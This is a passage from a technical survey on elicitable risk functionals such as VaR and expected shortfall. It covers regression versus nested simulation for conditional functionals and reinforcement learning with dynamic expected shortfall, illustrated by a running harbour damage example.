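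However, the second step is sensitive to extreme outcomes because it uses least squares, and it multiplies each excess over the quantile by 1/(1 − α) before squaring the error. He et al. replace squared error with a Huber loss whose threshold grows with the sample size, so that its bias disappears in large samples.

The joint score is better for comparing forecasters. Suppose two banks submit their own VaR and ES, and a supervisor judges the ES by the squared error from the second step. If losses never exceed 10, a bank can report 11 for both numbers. The second step then converts every outcome to 11, and the bank gets a perfect score of 0. An honest bank that reports 9 and 9.5 gets an average of about 3.1. The joint logarithmic score gives the honest bank the better (lower) score, 3.251 against 3.398. The same loophole affects training, so a program that uses squared error in the second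 step has to keep the quantile fixed there.

Emmer and colleagues suggest judging the two stages separately, but admit that this "need not necessarily entail optimal choice of forecast models". If one bank has the better VaR forecast and a competitor has the better second stage, two separate scores don't show which bank is better overall. They also propose testing ES forecasts through a set of four quantiles, which would let supervisors keep their existing methods for VaR.

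### How many numbers a functional needs

Variance and ES each need one other functional to be jointly elicitable. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) generalises this by defining the *elicitation complexity* of a functional as the smallest k for which one can calculate the functional from k jointly elicitable numbers. The variance has complexity 2, and Fissler and Ziegel show that ES also needs two numbers on reasonably large classes of distributions. The functional doesn't have to be one of the k numbers, so the square of the mean has complexity 1 because one can calculate it from the mean.

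The definition has to restrict which numbers count. Otherwise a forecaster could pack any finite list into one number by interleaving the digits. On a stormy day, the mean 06 and the second moment 60 would become 0660, and a judge could unpack it and score both parts. By the revelation principle the packed number is elicitable, so the variance would have complexity 1. But a tiny change in a packed number can mean a large change in one of its parts, so it would be very hard to learn from noisy data. The 2015 paper avoids this by using only functionals that have identification functions. Brehmer and Strokorb mention other restrictions and warn that a functional's complexity can depend on which one we choose.

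Some risk measures need more than two numbers. A weighted average of ES at L different levels is jointly elicitable with the L corresponding quantiles, so L + 1 numbers are enough. Pesenti and colleagues jointly elicit three numbers: VaR, ES, and a weighted average of ES and the mean. They present this as an improvement on the four they attribute to Fissler and Ziegel, but Fissler and Ziegel's L + 1 rule also gives three, because the mean is ES over all outcomes.

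Adding outputs doesn't make every functional jointly elicitable. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, the extreme value index has infinite elicitation complexity, so no finite list of well-behaved elicitable numbers determines how heavy the tail of a claim distribution is.

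## Replacing nested simulation with a regression

When a short list of outputs can recover a conditional functional, the remaining practical question is how much simulation this takes. The amount of simulation matters most when the functional is only an intermediate step. For example, a bank may want to know the probability that its portfolio loses more than a given sum within a year. The portfolio's value at the end of the year is a conditional expectation, the mean of all later payments given the state of the markets at that time. To estimate the probability, the bank needs this value in thousands of possible market states.

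### Simulation within simulation

The direct approach is *nested simulation*. For a single time step, an outer simulation draws M states, and an inner simulation draws N independent outcomes from each state. The average of those N outcomes, Ȳ, estimates m(X) in that state. The analyst applies a nonlinear function f to each average, then averages the results over the M states to estimate E[f(m(X))]. *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2008) uses this method for a portfolio. The outer step draws interest rates, share prices and other risk factors up to the horizon, and the inner step reprices every position from there.

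In the harbour, take f(m) = m². The target is E[m(X)²] = 0.75 × 2² + 0.25 × 6² = 12. (Subtracting the squared overall mean, 9, gives the variance of m(X).) In a state x, the average of N outcomes has mean m(x) and variance Var(Y | X = x)/N, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar Y^2\mid X=x] = m(x)^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x)}{N} .$$

Averaging over the weather gives 12 + 18/N. The nested estimate therefore has an expected value of 30 with one inner outcome per state and 13.8 with ten. Drawing more states doesn't help, because M doesn't appear in the formula.

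Each Ȳ is correct on average, so the bias comes entirely from squaring it. An estimate of 8 for a stormy day raises the square from 36 to 64, but an equally likely estimate of 4 lowers it only to 16. If f were linear, these errors would cancel, and a single outcome per state would be enough.

### Dividing the budget

With a budget of 1,000 outcomes, more inner outcomes per state mean fewer states. That reduces the bias but eventually makes the estimate noisier.

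| States | Outcomes per state | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 18 | 1.4 | 18.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Gordy and Juneja work out the best division when the budget Γ is large. For the probability of a large loss, they show that the bias is about θ/N, where θ is a constant, and the variance is about c/M for another constant c. If only the inner outcomes cost anything noticeable, MN = Γ, and the mean squared error is

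$$\frac{cN}{\Gamma} + \frac{\theta^2}{N^2} .$$

This is lowest when N grows like Γ^(1/3) and M like Γ^(2/3), and the mean squared error then shrinks like Γ^(−2/3). In the harbour example, the best N is about 1.5 Γ^(1/3), or 15 outcomes per state for a budget of 1,000 and 150 for a budget of a million. This thousandfold increase in budget reduces the root mean squared error by a factor of only about eleven, from about 2.4 to 0.21.

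Gordy and Juneja argue that nesting nevertheless takes less computation than practitioners think, because a large portfolio needs few inner outcomes. The pricing errors of its many positions partly cancel. They recommend separate inner simulations for each position, because sharing one set of scenarios, though seemingly more efficient, would make the errors correlated.

The rate can be worse if f has a kink. Suppose using a storm barrier costs 2, so the harbour master expects to save max(m(X) − 2, 0) by using it only when it is worthwhile. On a calm day m is exactly 2 and the saving is zero. Estimates above 2 give a positive saving, but estimates below 2 give zero and don't offset it, so the bias is about 1.2/√N instead of a multiple of 1/N. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) shows that the mean squared error shrinks at least as fast as Γ^(−2/3) if f is smooth. Its weaker bound, which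 also covers kinks, is Γ^(−1/2), with N and M growing at the same rate.

### One outcome per state

A regression spends the same budget on different states, with one outcome from each:

1. Draw M states, and simulate a single outcome from each, to get pairs (X₁, Y₁), …, (X_M, Y_M).
2. Choose a class of functions g, such as polynomials or neural networks of a given size.
3. Find the function ĝ in this class that minimises the average score (1/M) Σ S(g(X_i), Y_i). For a conditional mean, S can be squared error.
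4. Evaluate ĝ at the simulated states, or at new ones, and average f(ĝ(X)).

The third step relies on the theorem that a strictly consistent score recovers the conditional functional. For the harbour, let the class consist of one constant for calm days and one for stormy days. Then ĝ is the average damage in each group. About 0.75M days are calm and 0.25M are stormy, so the two averages have variances of about 16/(0.75M) and 24/(0.25M). Squaring them creates the same kind of bias as before, but now it is

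$$0.75\cdot\frac{16}{0.75M} + 0.25\cdot\frac{24}{0.25M} = \frac{40}{M} .$$

With 1,000 pairs, the regression has a bias of 0.04, compared with 1.8 for nested simulation with 100 states and ten outcomes each. Its root mean squared error is about 1.1, less than half that of the best nested scheme. With a million pairs, the error is about 0.035, compared with 0.21 for nested simulation.

The improvement comes from sharing outcomes between states. Nested simulation estimates the mean damage on a stormy day from only the ten outcomes drawn for that day, while the regression uses about 250 outcomes from stormy days. However, the regression draws ten times as many states, so the comparison is less favourable to it if simulating a state takes a lot of computation.

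The mean of m(X)² can also be estimated without a regression. Two independent outcomes from the same state satisfy E[YY′ | X] = m(X)², so the average of YY′ is an unbiased estimate of E[m(X)²] = 12. With 500 states and two outcomes each, its root mean squared error is about 1.5. Such a shortcut exists for powers of m, but generally not for a maximum or the probability of crossing a threshold, which risk managers usually need.

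### What the function class costs

Broadie, Du and Moallemi (2015), in *Risk Estimation via Regression*, show that the regression's mean squared error shrinks like Γ^(−1), compared with Γ^(−2/3) for standard nesting, until it reaches a floor. The floor depends on how far the chosen function class is from m.

If an analyst fits one constant to all days in the harbour, the result approaches 3, and the estimate of E[m(X)²] approaches 9 instead of 12. In general, let g* be the best approximation to m in a class that contains all sums and multiples of its members. Then

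$$\mathbb{E}[m(X)^2] - \mathbb{E}[g^*(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}(m(X)-g^*(X))^2 ,$$

so the regression underestimates this target by the squared distance from m to the class, however many pairs it uses.

A larger class of functions can approximate m more closely, but it has more parameters to estimate from the same data. Suppose there were 100 kinds of weather, each with a conditional variance of 20, and the regression fitted a separate constant to each. With M pairs, the bias from noise would be 100 × 20/M, which is 2 when M is 1,000. Nested simulation with ten outcomes per state would have the same bias, 20/10 = 2. The regression is better only if it can describe m with far fewer parameters than there are states.

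Smoothness makes such a description possible. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) studies least squares over a *sieve*, a function class that grows with the sample. It reviews earlier results showing that the best division of the budget depends on the assumptions about m. Without any assumptions, the number of states should grow like Γ^(2/3), as in Gordy and Juneja's scheme. If m is smooth enough, it can grow like Γ, with a bounded number of outcomes from each state.

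How smooth m must be depends on the number of inputs. If we know only that m has two bounded derivatives, the best mean squared error that any method can guarantee for m shrinks like n^(−4/(4+d)) for n pairs and d inputs. Halving the error then takes 2.4 times as many pairs with one input and about 860 times as many with 35. This is a worst case, and a network can do much better if m depends mainly on a few combinations of the inputs. But we can't count on that in advance, whereas the rate of nested simulation doesn't depend on d.

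An analyst who knows the conditional distributions can also reuse outcomes across states without a function class. On a calm day in the harbour, damage of 10 has probability 0.2, and on a stormy day 0.6. To reuse calm outcomes for a storm, we can count each damage of 10 with weight 0.6/0.2 = 3 and each damage of 0 with weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The weighted damage averages 0.2 × 3 × 10 = 6, which is the expected damage on a stormy day. *Efficient Nested Simulation Experiment Design via the Likelihood Ratio Method* (2020) pools inner outcomes in this way. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) obtains a mean squared error of order Γ^(−1) from recycled outcomes and points out that the analyst has no basis functions to choose. Reweighting makes estimates noisier when the states differ a lot. Here, a reweighted calm outcome has a variance of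 144, compared with 24 for an outcome simulated from a storm.

### When to draw more than one outcome

One outcome per state isn't always best for a regression either. In *How many inner simulations to compute conditional expectations with least-square Monte Carlo?*, Alfonsi, Lapeyre and Lelong (2022) fit g to the average of K outcomes from each state. In the harbour example, averaging reduces the unavoidable part of the expected loss from 18 to 18/K without changing which g is best.

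The best K depends on a comparison of two sources of error. Let C be the cost of an outcome divided by the cost of a state. For a model with a single parameter, the best K is approximately

$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{B}{C\,A}} ,$$

where B measures the noise in the outcomes and A measures how badly the best function in the class fits m. For a constant forecast in the harbour, B = 18 and A = 3. If outcomes and states cost the same, two or three outcomes per state are best, and they save about a seventh of the computing time. If an outcome costs a hundredth as much as a state, the best K is about 24, and the same accuracy takes less than a quarter of the time that K = 1 would need. If the class contains m, A is zero and the formula sets no upper limit on K, because then only the total number of outcomes matters (as long as there are enough different states to determine g).

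Abbas-Turki, Crépey and Saadeddine (2022), in *Pathwise CVA Regressions With Oversimulated Defaults*, use a related idea for a bank's *credit valuation adjustment* (CVA), the expected loss from clients who default while they owe the bank money. Market prices are slow to simulate, while defaults are quick to simulate but rare, and cause most of the noise. Including defaults in the simulation might require 100 times as many runs. Abbas-Turki et al. therefore simulate a few hundred paths of client defaults for each simulated path of market prices. Their error bound also shows that below a certain number of market paths, adding default paths cannot reduce the error enough.

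### Quantiles and expected shortfall

Regression on simulated outcomes predates the term "elicitable". Longstaff and Schwartz popularized it in 2001, using least squares to price American options. Elicitability extends the same four steps from conditional means to other functionals by changing the score in the third step.

Suppose again that damage at wind force x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2x, so the conditional 0.9-quantile is 1.8x. If nested simulation draws ten outcomes per state and uses the ninth smallest as its estimate, that estimate averages only 1.64x, so it is biased even before the analyst applies f. A regression with the pinball loss needs only one damage outcome per sampled wind force to recover 1.8x.

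The difference is larger for ES. The bank would have to simulate 1,000 inner outcomes in every state to get 25 in the worst 2.5%. With a regression, it can fit VaR and ES from one outcome per state. In a model of lending between banks, Antunes and colleagues replace the average bank's reserves with a quantile of the reserves by changing the score and keeping the same algorithm.

### Checking the fit without knowing the truth

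We can measure how close a fitted function g is to m by drawing two independent outcomes, Y and Y′, from each test state X. The product (Y − g(X))(Y′ − g(X)) averages to the mean squared distance between g and m, which can't be determined from the loss alone. Abbas-Turki and colleagues use this identity in a test they call the twin Monte Carlo validation procedure. It works for any forecast g, including one from nested simulation.

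The average product is a noisy estimate. If g is exactly right in the harbour, a single product has mean zero and a standard deviation of about 18. With 10,000 test states, the standard error is about 0.18, so the check can't distinguish a perfect forecast from one with a mean squared error of 0.2. With a million test states, the standard error is 0.018 and the difference is obvious. The estimate can also be negative, even though it estimates a squared distance. *CVA Sensitivities, Hedging and Risk* (2024) therefore also reports an upper bound, which adds two standard errors to the estimate before taking the square root. An analyst who only needs to know which of two fits is closer to m can compare their ordinary losses on new data, because the unavoidable noise is the same for both.

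The two outcomes must be independent given X. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, only the fishing fleet can suffer damage and it is away one day in five. If the simulator fixes whether the fleet is away and then draws both outcomes, the correct damage forecasts based on the weather, 2 and 6, will appear to have a mean squared error of 3, because the check then measures their distance from the mean given both the weather and whether the fleet is away.

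A small average distance between g and m also doesn't guarantee that everything calculated from g is accurate. For a function like max(m − 4, 0), which never changes faster than m, the error in the final average is at most the root mean squared distance between g and m. The error in the probability that m(X) exceeds a threshold has no such bound, because a tiny error in g can put many states on the wrong side of the threshold. *CVA Sensitivities, Hedging and Risk* warns that a good fit doesn't imply accurate derivatives, which traders use for hedging.

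A similar check works for other functionals. Replace the errors with an identification function V:

$$\mathbb{E}[V(g(X),Y)\,V(g(X),Y')] = \mathbb{E}\big(\mathbb{E}[V(g(X),Y)\mid X]\big)^2 .$$

If the forecast for the 0.9-quantile is 1.6x instead of 1.8x, damage stays below the forecast 80% of the time, and the check gives (0.8 − 0.9)² = 0.01. This measures the error in probability, not in euros of damage. Barrera and colleagues also show how to estimate the distance to the true conditional VaR and ES without nested simulation.

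### When nested simulation is still better

*CVA Sensitivities, Hedging and Risk* uses the twin check to compare both methods on a simulated portfolio of 500 interest rate swaps with eight clients. The nested version draws 131,072 outer paths with 1,024 inner paths each, while the regressions use one outcome per outer path. The table shows the estimated root mean squared error of the future CVA, as a percentage of today's CVA.

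| Inputs | Years ahead | Nested simulation | Neural network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 1 | 9.2% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| 35 | 3.5 | 8.8% | 12.0% | 15.7% |
| 98 | 1 | 9.4% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| 98 | 3.5 | 9.7% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

With 35 inputs and a one-year horizon, the network is almost as accurate as nested simulation and takes about 30 seconds instead of 40 minutes. When 63 model parameters also vary, bringing the number of inputs to 98, the network's error is more than twice as large. The comparison doesn't equalize computing time, and the network might have improved with more data or tuning. Still, one would expect these results if adding inputs makes a regression less accurate but doesn't affect nested simulation.

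Gordy and Juneja had made this objection to regression years earlier. They considered it suitable when the state has few dimensions and the relationship isn't too nonlinear, but warned that the basis functions need careful choice and that the resulting bias is hard to assess. The bias of nested simulation has a known form, so one can partly remove it. In the harbour, doubling the estimate based on N outcomes and subtracting the one based on N/2 gives 2(12 + 18/N) − (12 + 36/N) = 12. Gordy and Juneja use a jackknife, a more general version of this correction.

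Newer methods reduce the computation that nesting requires. Broadie, Du and Moallemi, in *Efficient Risk Estimation via Nested Sequential Simulation*, choose during the simulation which states get more inner outcomes. For a loss probability, a state needs more only if another outcome could plausibly move its estimate across the threshold. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) starts from a crude estimate with few inner outcomes in many states and adds corrections estimated from fewer states. In the harbour example, the estimate with one outcome is 30 on average. Going from one outcome to two changes it by −9, from two to four by −4.5, and so on, and the corrections add up to −18. Later corrections need more outcomes per state but vary less, so they need fewer states.

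*Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations* (2025) combines this approach with antithetic sampling, which splits the inner outcomes into two halves with averages a and b. The correction is f at the overall average minus the mean of f(a) and f(b). If f is the square, this equals −(a − b)²/4, which is close to zero when a and b are close.

Nested simulation is also the simplest choice for someone who needs m in only a few states. A thousand simulated outcomes of one storm estimate its mean damage with a standard error of about 0.15, without any function class. But the method requires a simulator that can restart from a given state. Coache and colleagues point out that this may be impossible with data from trading markets or medical trials, where each state occurs once. A regression can still learn from such data, but the twin check isn't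 available.

Abbas-Turki and colleagues suggest that banks run the twin check before each use of the learned values, and the slower nested simulation only periodically, for instance after a significant change in the risk model or to examine the tails.

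## Learning conditional functionals over many time steps

Predicting a portfolio's value in a year takes one layer of conditional expectations. Many problems have a layer at every date, because the best decision today depends on what will be best tomorrow. Nested simulation then quickly becomes impossible. If we simulate 100 outcomes from each state, each starting state needs a million outcomes for three dates and 10²⁰ for ten. Regression needs only one set of paths for all the dates, but each date's regression depends on the ones for later dates.

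### Deciding when to stop

Longstaff and Schwartz's 2001 least-squares method deals with this problem for American options, which the owner can exercise at any of several dates. Suppose an option lets its owner sell a share for 10 euros next month or the month after. The share price rises or falls by 3 euros each month with equal probability, and money received a month later is worth 1/1.05 as much. If the price next month is 6, exercising gains 4. Waiting gains 7 or 1, an average of 4, which is worth 3.81 after discounting, so the owner should exercise. If the price is 8, exercising gains 2 and waiting is worth 2.38, so the owner should wait.

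With realistic prices, nobody can work out the value of waiting by hand, so Longstaff and Schwartz estimate it by regression:

1. Simulate many price paths and record the payoff of each path at the last date.
2. Go back one date and regress the discounted later payoffs on the current price, using only paths on which exercising would gain something.
3. Wherever exercising gains more than the fitted value of waiting, replace the later payoff with the current one.
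4. Repeat until the first date, then average the discounted payoffs.

The regression targets are always simulated payoffs. The fitted function is used only to decide when to exercise, so an error in it matters only if it changes a decision. At a price of 8, estimating the value of waiting as 2.1 instead of 2.38 doesn't change the decision, so it costs nothing. At a price of 6, estimating it as 4.1 instead of 3.81 leads the owner to wait when they should exercise, which costs 0.19 on average.

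An analyst could instead use the larger of the exercise gain and the fitted value as the target for the previous date. This removes the noise of later price moves from the target, but it passes on errors in the fit, which don't average out. Suppose that at a price of 6 the exercise gain is 4 and the fitted value is equally likely to be 3.51 or 4.11. The larger figure is then 4 or 4.11, which averages 4.055, above the true value of 4.

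### When the target contains the fitted function

Reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns which actions lead to low costs, often uses fitted values as targets. Let V(s) be the expected total of all future costs from state s. If the next step costs c and leads to state s′, then V(s) = E[c + V(s′) | s]. It is tempting to train a network for V by minimising the squared difference between the two sides,

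$$\mathbb{E}\,(V(s)-c-V(s'))^2 .$$

This looks like an ordinary regression with target W = c + V(s′). For a given s, the variance decomposition gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(V(s)-W)^2\mid s] = (V(s)-\mathbb{E}[W\mid s])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(W\mid s) .$$

In an ordinary regression, the program can't change the last term. Here the target contains V(s′), so the program can reduce the loss by making V vary less across the possible next states.

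In the harbour, suppose a program forecasts the next day's damage in the evening and again in the morning, when the weather is known. The evening forecast v₀ has the morning forecast as its target. The morning forecasts, v_c for calm and v_s for stormy weather, have the damage itself as their target. The expected loss is

$$0.75(v_0-v_c)^2 + 0.25(v_0-v_s)^2 + 0.75(v_c-2)^2 + 0.25(v_s-6)^2 + 18 .$$

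| | Evening | Calm morning | Stormy morning | Evening loss | Morning loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional means | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Minimiser of the loss | 3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 0.75 | 18.75 | 19.5 |

The minimiser moves both morning forecasts halfway to the overall mean, and more data or a larger network won't correct this. If a barrier that prevents all damage costs 5, the harbour master should put it up on stormy mornings, but would leave it down if they relied on a forecast of 4.5.

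The usual remedy is to *freeze* the target. The program keeps a copy of the network, calculates c + V(s′) with the copy, and treats the result as a recorded number. The variance term is then constant, and squared error recovers the conditional mean of the target. The program periodically replaces the copy with the current network.

If all the harbour forecasts start at 0, the first fit gives the correct morning forecasts of 2 and 6, but the evening forecast stays at 0 because its frozen target is 0. After the program updates the copy, the next fit gives an evening forecast of 3. Correct values therefore move back one step per update, so an episode with 250 steps needs about 250 updates even if every fit is perfect. The loss is also hard to interpret, because in this example it rises from 18 to 21 as the forecasts become correct.

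A simulator that can restart from s offers another remedy. Draw two independent next steps, with costs c′ and c″ and next states s′ and s″, and multiply the two errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[(V(s)-c'-V(s'))(V(s)-c''-V(s''))\mid s] = (V(s)-\mathbb{E}[W\mid s])^2 .$$

The identity behind the paired-outcome check removes the variance term, so nothing has to be frozen. But it depends on squared error. For a quantile, one could multiply two identification functions instead, but each takes only two values. A small change to the network usually leaves both unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero and gradient descent can't use it to improve the network.

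This problem can be worse with other losses. The lowest expected value of the logarithmic score for VaR and ES is log ES + 1, so a program that can change its own targets could lower the score by 0.69 just by halving all the costs it predicts. Subtracting log y from the score would prevent this. A term that depends only on the outcome normally doesn't affect which prediction is best, but here the outcome contains the fitted function. Even with this correction, the program could still lower the score by making its targets less variable.

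### Expected shortfall at every step

Coache and colleagues brought this approach to reinforcement learning for agents that should avoid large losses. They measure the risk of a state by

$$V_t(s) = \mathrm{ES}\big(c_t + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\big),$$

starting with the ES of the last cost and working backwards. This *dynamic* ES is the ES of the next cost plus the risk of everything after it.

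Minimising the ES of the total cost instead can produce a plan that the agent later wants to abandon. In one of their examples, the agent makes two moves, each up or down, and α is 0.9. At the start, "up, then down" has the lowest ES, −0.7, compared with 0 for moving up twice. But after the first move, the agent may reach a state where moving down has an ES of 2 and moving up has an ES of 0, so it would no longer follow the original plan. An agent that minimises dynamic ES avoids this conflict by choosing to move up twice from the start.

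Dynamic ES is also far more cautious than the ES of the total cost. If daily costs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the ES at level 0.95 of the total over a year of 252 trading days is about 33. Dynamic ES adds up the daily ES of 2.06 and gives about 520.

When estimating conditional means, a program can avoid fitted targets by using the total of the costs that actually follow as its target, as Longstaff and Schwartz do. This works because conditional means have the tower property. ES lacks this property, so the target for dynamic ES must include V_{t+1}.

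Coache and colleagues use one network for the VaR and another, with nonnegative output, for the difference between ES and VaR, so that ES can never be below VaR. Time is an additional input, so the same two networks cover every step. Training alternates between estimating the risk and improving the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions:

1. Simulate complete episodes with the current policy.
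2. At every step, calculate the joint VaR and ES score with c_t plus the frozen estimate of V_{t+1} as the outcome.
3. Adjust the two networks to lower the total score, and update the frozen copy at regular intervals.
4. Hold the risk estimates fixed and adjust the policy to make actions that led to large losses less likely.

Each visited state needs only the one state that followed it in the episode. In the fourth step, only outcomes above the VaR affect the policy. At α = 0.9, about one in ten outcomes is above it, so Coache and colleagues use ten times as many episodes in that step.

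They compare this method with an earlier one that simulates extra transitions from every visited state. In the test, an agent trades an asset whose price tends to return to 1. It trades on five dates and pays trading costs and a penalty for any position left at the end. The two methods produce similar policies except at extreme prices, which few training episodes reach. The new method takes about half as long to train. They suspect most of the time saved comes from the policy updates, for which the older method has to simulate again.

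This evidence is encouraging but limited. The problem has no known solution, so the result shows that the methods agree but not that either is accurate. Coache and colleagues note that the comparison isn't exhaustive, since running time also depends on the code and the number of inner transitions. The method could also learn from data in which each state occurs only once, but all their experiments use simulators. Even the one with eight real stocks uses historical prices only to estimate the model that generates the training data.

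### How errors grow backwards in time

Coache and colleagues also prove an approximation theorem. For a fixed policy and any chosen margin, there are networks whose VaR and ES estimates are within that margin at every step. The proof works backwards from the last step. Let e_t be the sum of the largest errors of the two networks at time t, and δ the new error that the networks add at each step. Their bounds give

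$$e_t \le \delta + 3\,e_{t+1} .$$

With five steps, the error at the start could be as large as 121δ, and with twelve it could be 265,720δ.

The factor of 3 comes from bounding the two networks separately and then adding the bounds. One can do better by looking at their sum, the estimate V̂_t of the ES. If a cost changes by at most 1 in every outcome, its ES also changes by at most 1. Therefore

$$\max_s|\hat V_t(s)-V_t(s)| \le \delta_t + \max_s|\hat V_{t+1}(s)-V_{t+1}(s)| ,$$

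where δ_t is the largest difference between V̂_t and the exact ES of the target that uses V̂_{t+1}. The errors now add up instead of tripling. Twelve steps give at most 12 times the largest δ_t.

But this bounds the worst error over all states, while training reduces an average error. Suppose the estimate is too high by 10 in exactly the worst 5% of next states and correct elsewhere. The average error is 0.5, and a conditional mean at the previous step would be off by the same amount. The ES at level 0.95 would be off by 10, because it depends only on those worst states, which also have the least data.

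The theorem shows that good networks exist, but not that gradient descent finds them or how many episodes that would take. Coache and colleagues recommend training the risk networks for longer when there are many time steps, since each estimate relies on the estimates at later steps.

There is also a gap in the proof. The usual networks are continuous functions of the state, so they can approximate V_t everywhere only if V_t is continuous too. The proof shows that ES changes little if the random cost changes little, but not that neighbouring states have similar costs. Suppose the cost is 10 when the wind measurement is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The stated conditions hold, because the cost is bounded and its quantiles are unique. But V jumps from 0 to 10, so any continuous function is wrong by at least 5 somewhere near the jump. A trading penalty that applies only above a position limit could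 cause the same problem. Assuming that V_t is continuous on a closed and bounded set of states would close the gap. Without that assumption, a network can still make the average error small, because it has to be wrong only in a narrow band.

### A year of daily hedging

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) reports a harder test, with 252 daily steps. The agent has sold a one-year option on a basket of four US bank stocks and trades the stocks every day to offset the option's risk. The state has 19 numbers, including prices, volatilities and correlations, whereas the state in Coache and colleagues' trading comparison had three.

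Zhang and Godin first had to stop the training from diverging. The logarithmic score becomes flat when the ES is large. If the ES estimate is off by 1, the expected score rises by about 0.02 when the true ES is 5, but by less than 0.00003 when it is 137. With dynamic ES, the risk accumulates over the year, so estimates for the early days fall in this flat region.

Their solution uses the fact that adding a constant to a cost adds the same constant to its VaR and ES, without changing which action is best. They divide the year into blocks of days and train the last block first. Then they freeze its estimates and train the block before it, subtracting a constant from the targets to keep them small. Each day has its own pair of networks. Without the constants, training tended to diverge whether they trained the blocks backwards or all days at once. It also tended to diverge when they kept the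 constants but used a single network for all blocks. One network with time as an input was enough for Coache and colleagues' short episodes, but evidently not for this year-long problem.

Zhang and Godin also compare six scores for VaR and ES. All six are strictly consistent, so the choice wouldn't matter with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, but in practice it matters a lot. Zhang and Godin check two of the learned risk estimates at α = 0.95 against a separate network trained on nested simulation.

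| Score | Learned dynamic ES | Nested estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 137.47 | 150.20 | 8% |
| Rational | 108.21 | 153.82 | 30% |

The rational score uses a convex function that levels off, so it is less sensitive to extreme costs. Spread over 252 days, the shortfall is about 0.05 dollars a day for the logarithmic score and 0.18 dollars for the rational score, but small daily errors in the same direction add up.

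Nested simulation also tends to underestimate ES, because ES is the lowest expected cost of a reserve, and the lowest average cost in a finite sample is on average below that. So the true shortfalls may be larger.

The agents perform reasonably well despite the errors in their risk estimates. Zhang and Godin compare them with an agent trained to minimise the ES of the total loss at the end of the year. They also test all the agents on options with shorter lives. The table shows the ES of the final loss, in dollars, at level 0.95. The option costs about 12 dollars.

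| Training objective | 12 months | 10 months | 6 months | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES of the total loss | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| Dynamic ES, logarithmic score | 4.89 | 4.34 | 3.64 | 3.58 |
| Dynamic ES, rational score | 5.32 | 4.78 | 3.93 | 3.66 |

The agent trained on the total loss performs best over the full year, as expected, because the test uses the objective it was trained on. It also gains 0.22 dollars on average over the year, whereas the agent trained with the logarithmic score loses 1.11 dollars. According to Zhang and Godin, the agent trained on the total loss holds more stock to earn the market's average return, which it uses as a buffer against losses. This buffer works less well over short periods, and the agents trained on dynamic ES have lower risk at six months or less.

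It isn't clear which score to prefer in general. The logarithmic score leads to lower full-year risk than the rational one at α = 0.95 and 0.975, but higher risk at 0.925 and 0.99. Zhang and Godin suggest that sensitivity to extreme costs is less useful at 0.925 and makes training unstable at 0.99, where such costs are rare. Similar scores behave alike in their results, which supports this explanation. But they used a fixed random seed, and runs with other seeds would show how stable the ranking is.

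### Dividing risk between assets

A *risk budgeting* portfolio divides its total risk among its assets in fixed proportions, for instance equally. If two assets have independent, normally distributed returns with mean zero and standard deviations of 1 and 2, an investor splits the expected shortfall (ES) equally by investing twice as much in the first asset as in the second. Pesenti and colleagues extend the idea to investors who rebalance over many periods and measure risk dynamically.

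They show that the investor can find such a portfolio by solving a convex problem at each date. Let R(θ) be the risk of holding amounts θ₁, …, θ_n, and let b_i be the share of risk intended for asset i. In the one-period case, the investor minimises

$$R(\theta) - \sum_i b_i \log\theta_i .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to θ_i to zero gives θ_i ∂R/∂θ_i = b_i. The left side is asset i's contribution to the total risk, so each asset contributes its intended share. Pesenti and colleagues also prove that, under technical conditions, every risk budgeting strategy with an initial wealth of 1 and no money added later is a rescaled solution of these problems.

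Calculating the derivative takes more than VaR and ES. If the risk measure averages ES at level 0.9 with the mean, an outcome in the worst tenth counts for more than the others, so the program has to know how each outcome ranks among those that were possible from the same state. Pesenti and colleagues therefore train a network F(x, z) for the whole conditional distribution function by minimising the expected value of

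$$\int (F(x,z)-\mathbf{1}(y\le z))^2\,dz .$$

For each z, this loss is the squared error for the yes-or-no question "is the outcome at most z?", so the best F(x, z) is the conditional probability of a yes. In the harbour example with z = 5, that probability would be 0.8 on a calm day and 0.4 on a stormy one. The network learns this probability, itself a conditional mean, for every threshold at once, rather than approximating a quantile or the mean of the outcome.

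The risk estimates again need a frozen target. Pesenti and colleagues move the copy's parameters a small fraction τ of the way towards the current ones at every update, rather than replacing the copy at intervals. This makes the targets change gradually. With τ = 0.01, the old parameters lose half their weight after about 69 updates.

Their example has five assets and twelve monthly decisions. They use *recurrent* networks because they weren't sure that today's prices contain all the information the investor needs. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read, so its output can depend on the entire history.

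### Responding to a population

Recurrent networks are central to the method of Antunes and colleagues because the information set is a path. In their main example, many banks borrow and lend, and each bank's reserves X_t move towards the average across all banks. Each bank faces its own random shocks and a shock shared by all banks. With very many banks, only the individual shocks average out, so the average is S_t, the conditional mean of X_t given the path of the shared shock up to time t.

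Antunes and colleagues draw one bank for each shared path, where nested simulation would draw many, and train a recurrent network to predict the bank's reserves from the shared shock by minimizing squared error. The network can't predict the bank's own shocks, so predicting S_t minimizes its expected squared error.

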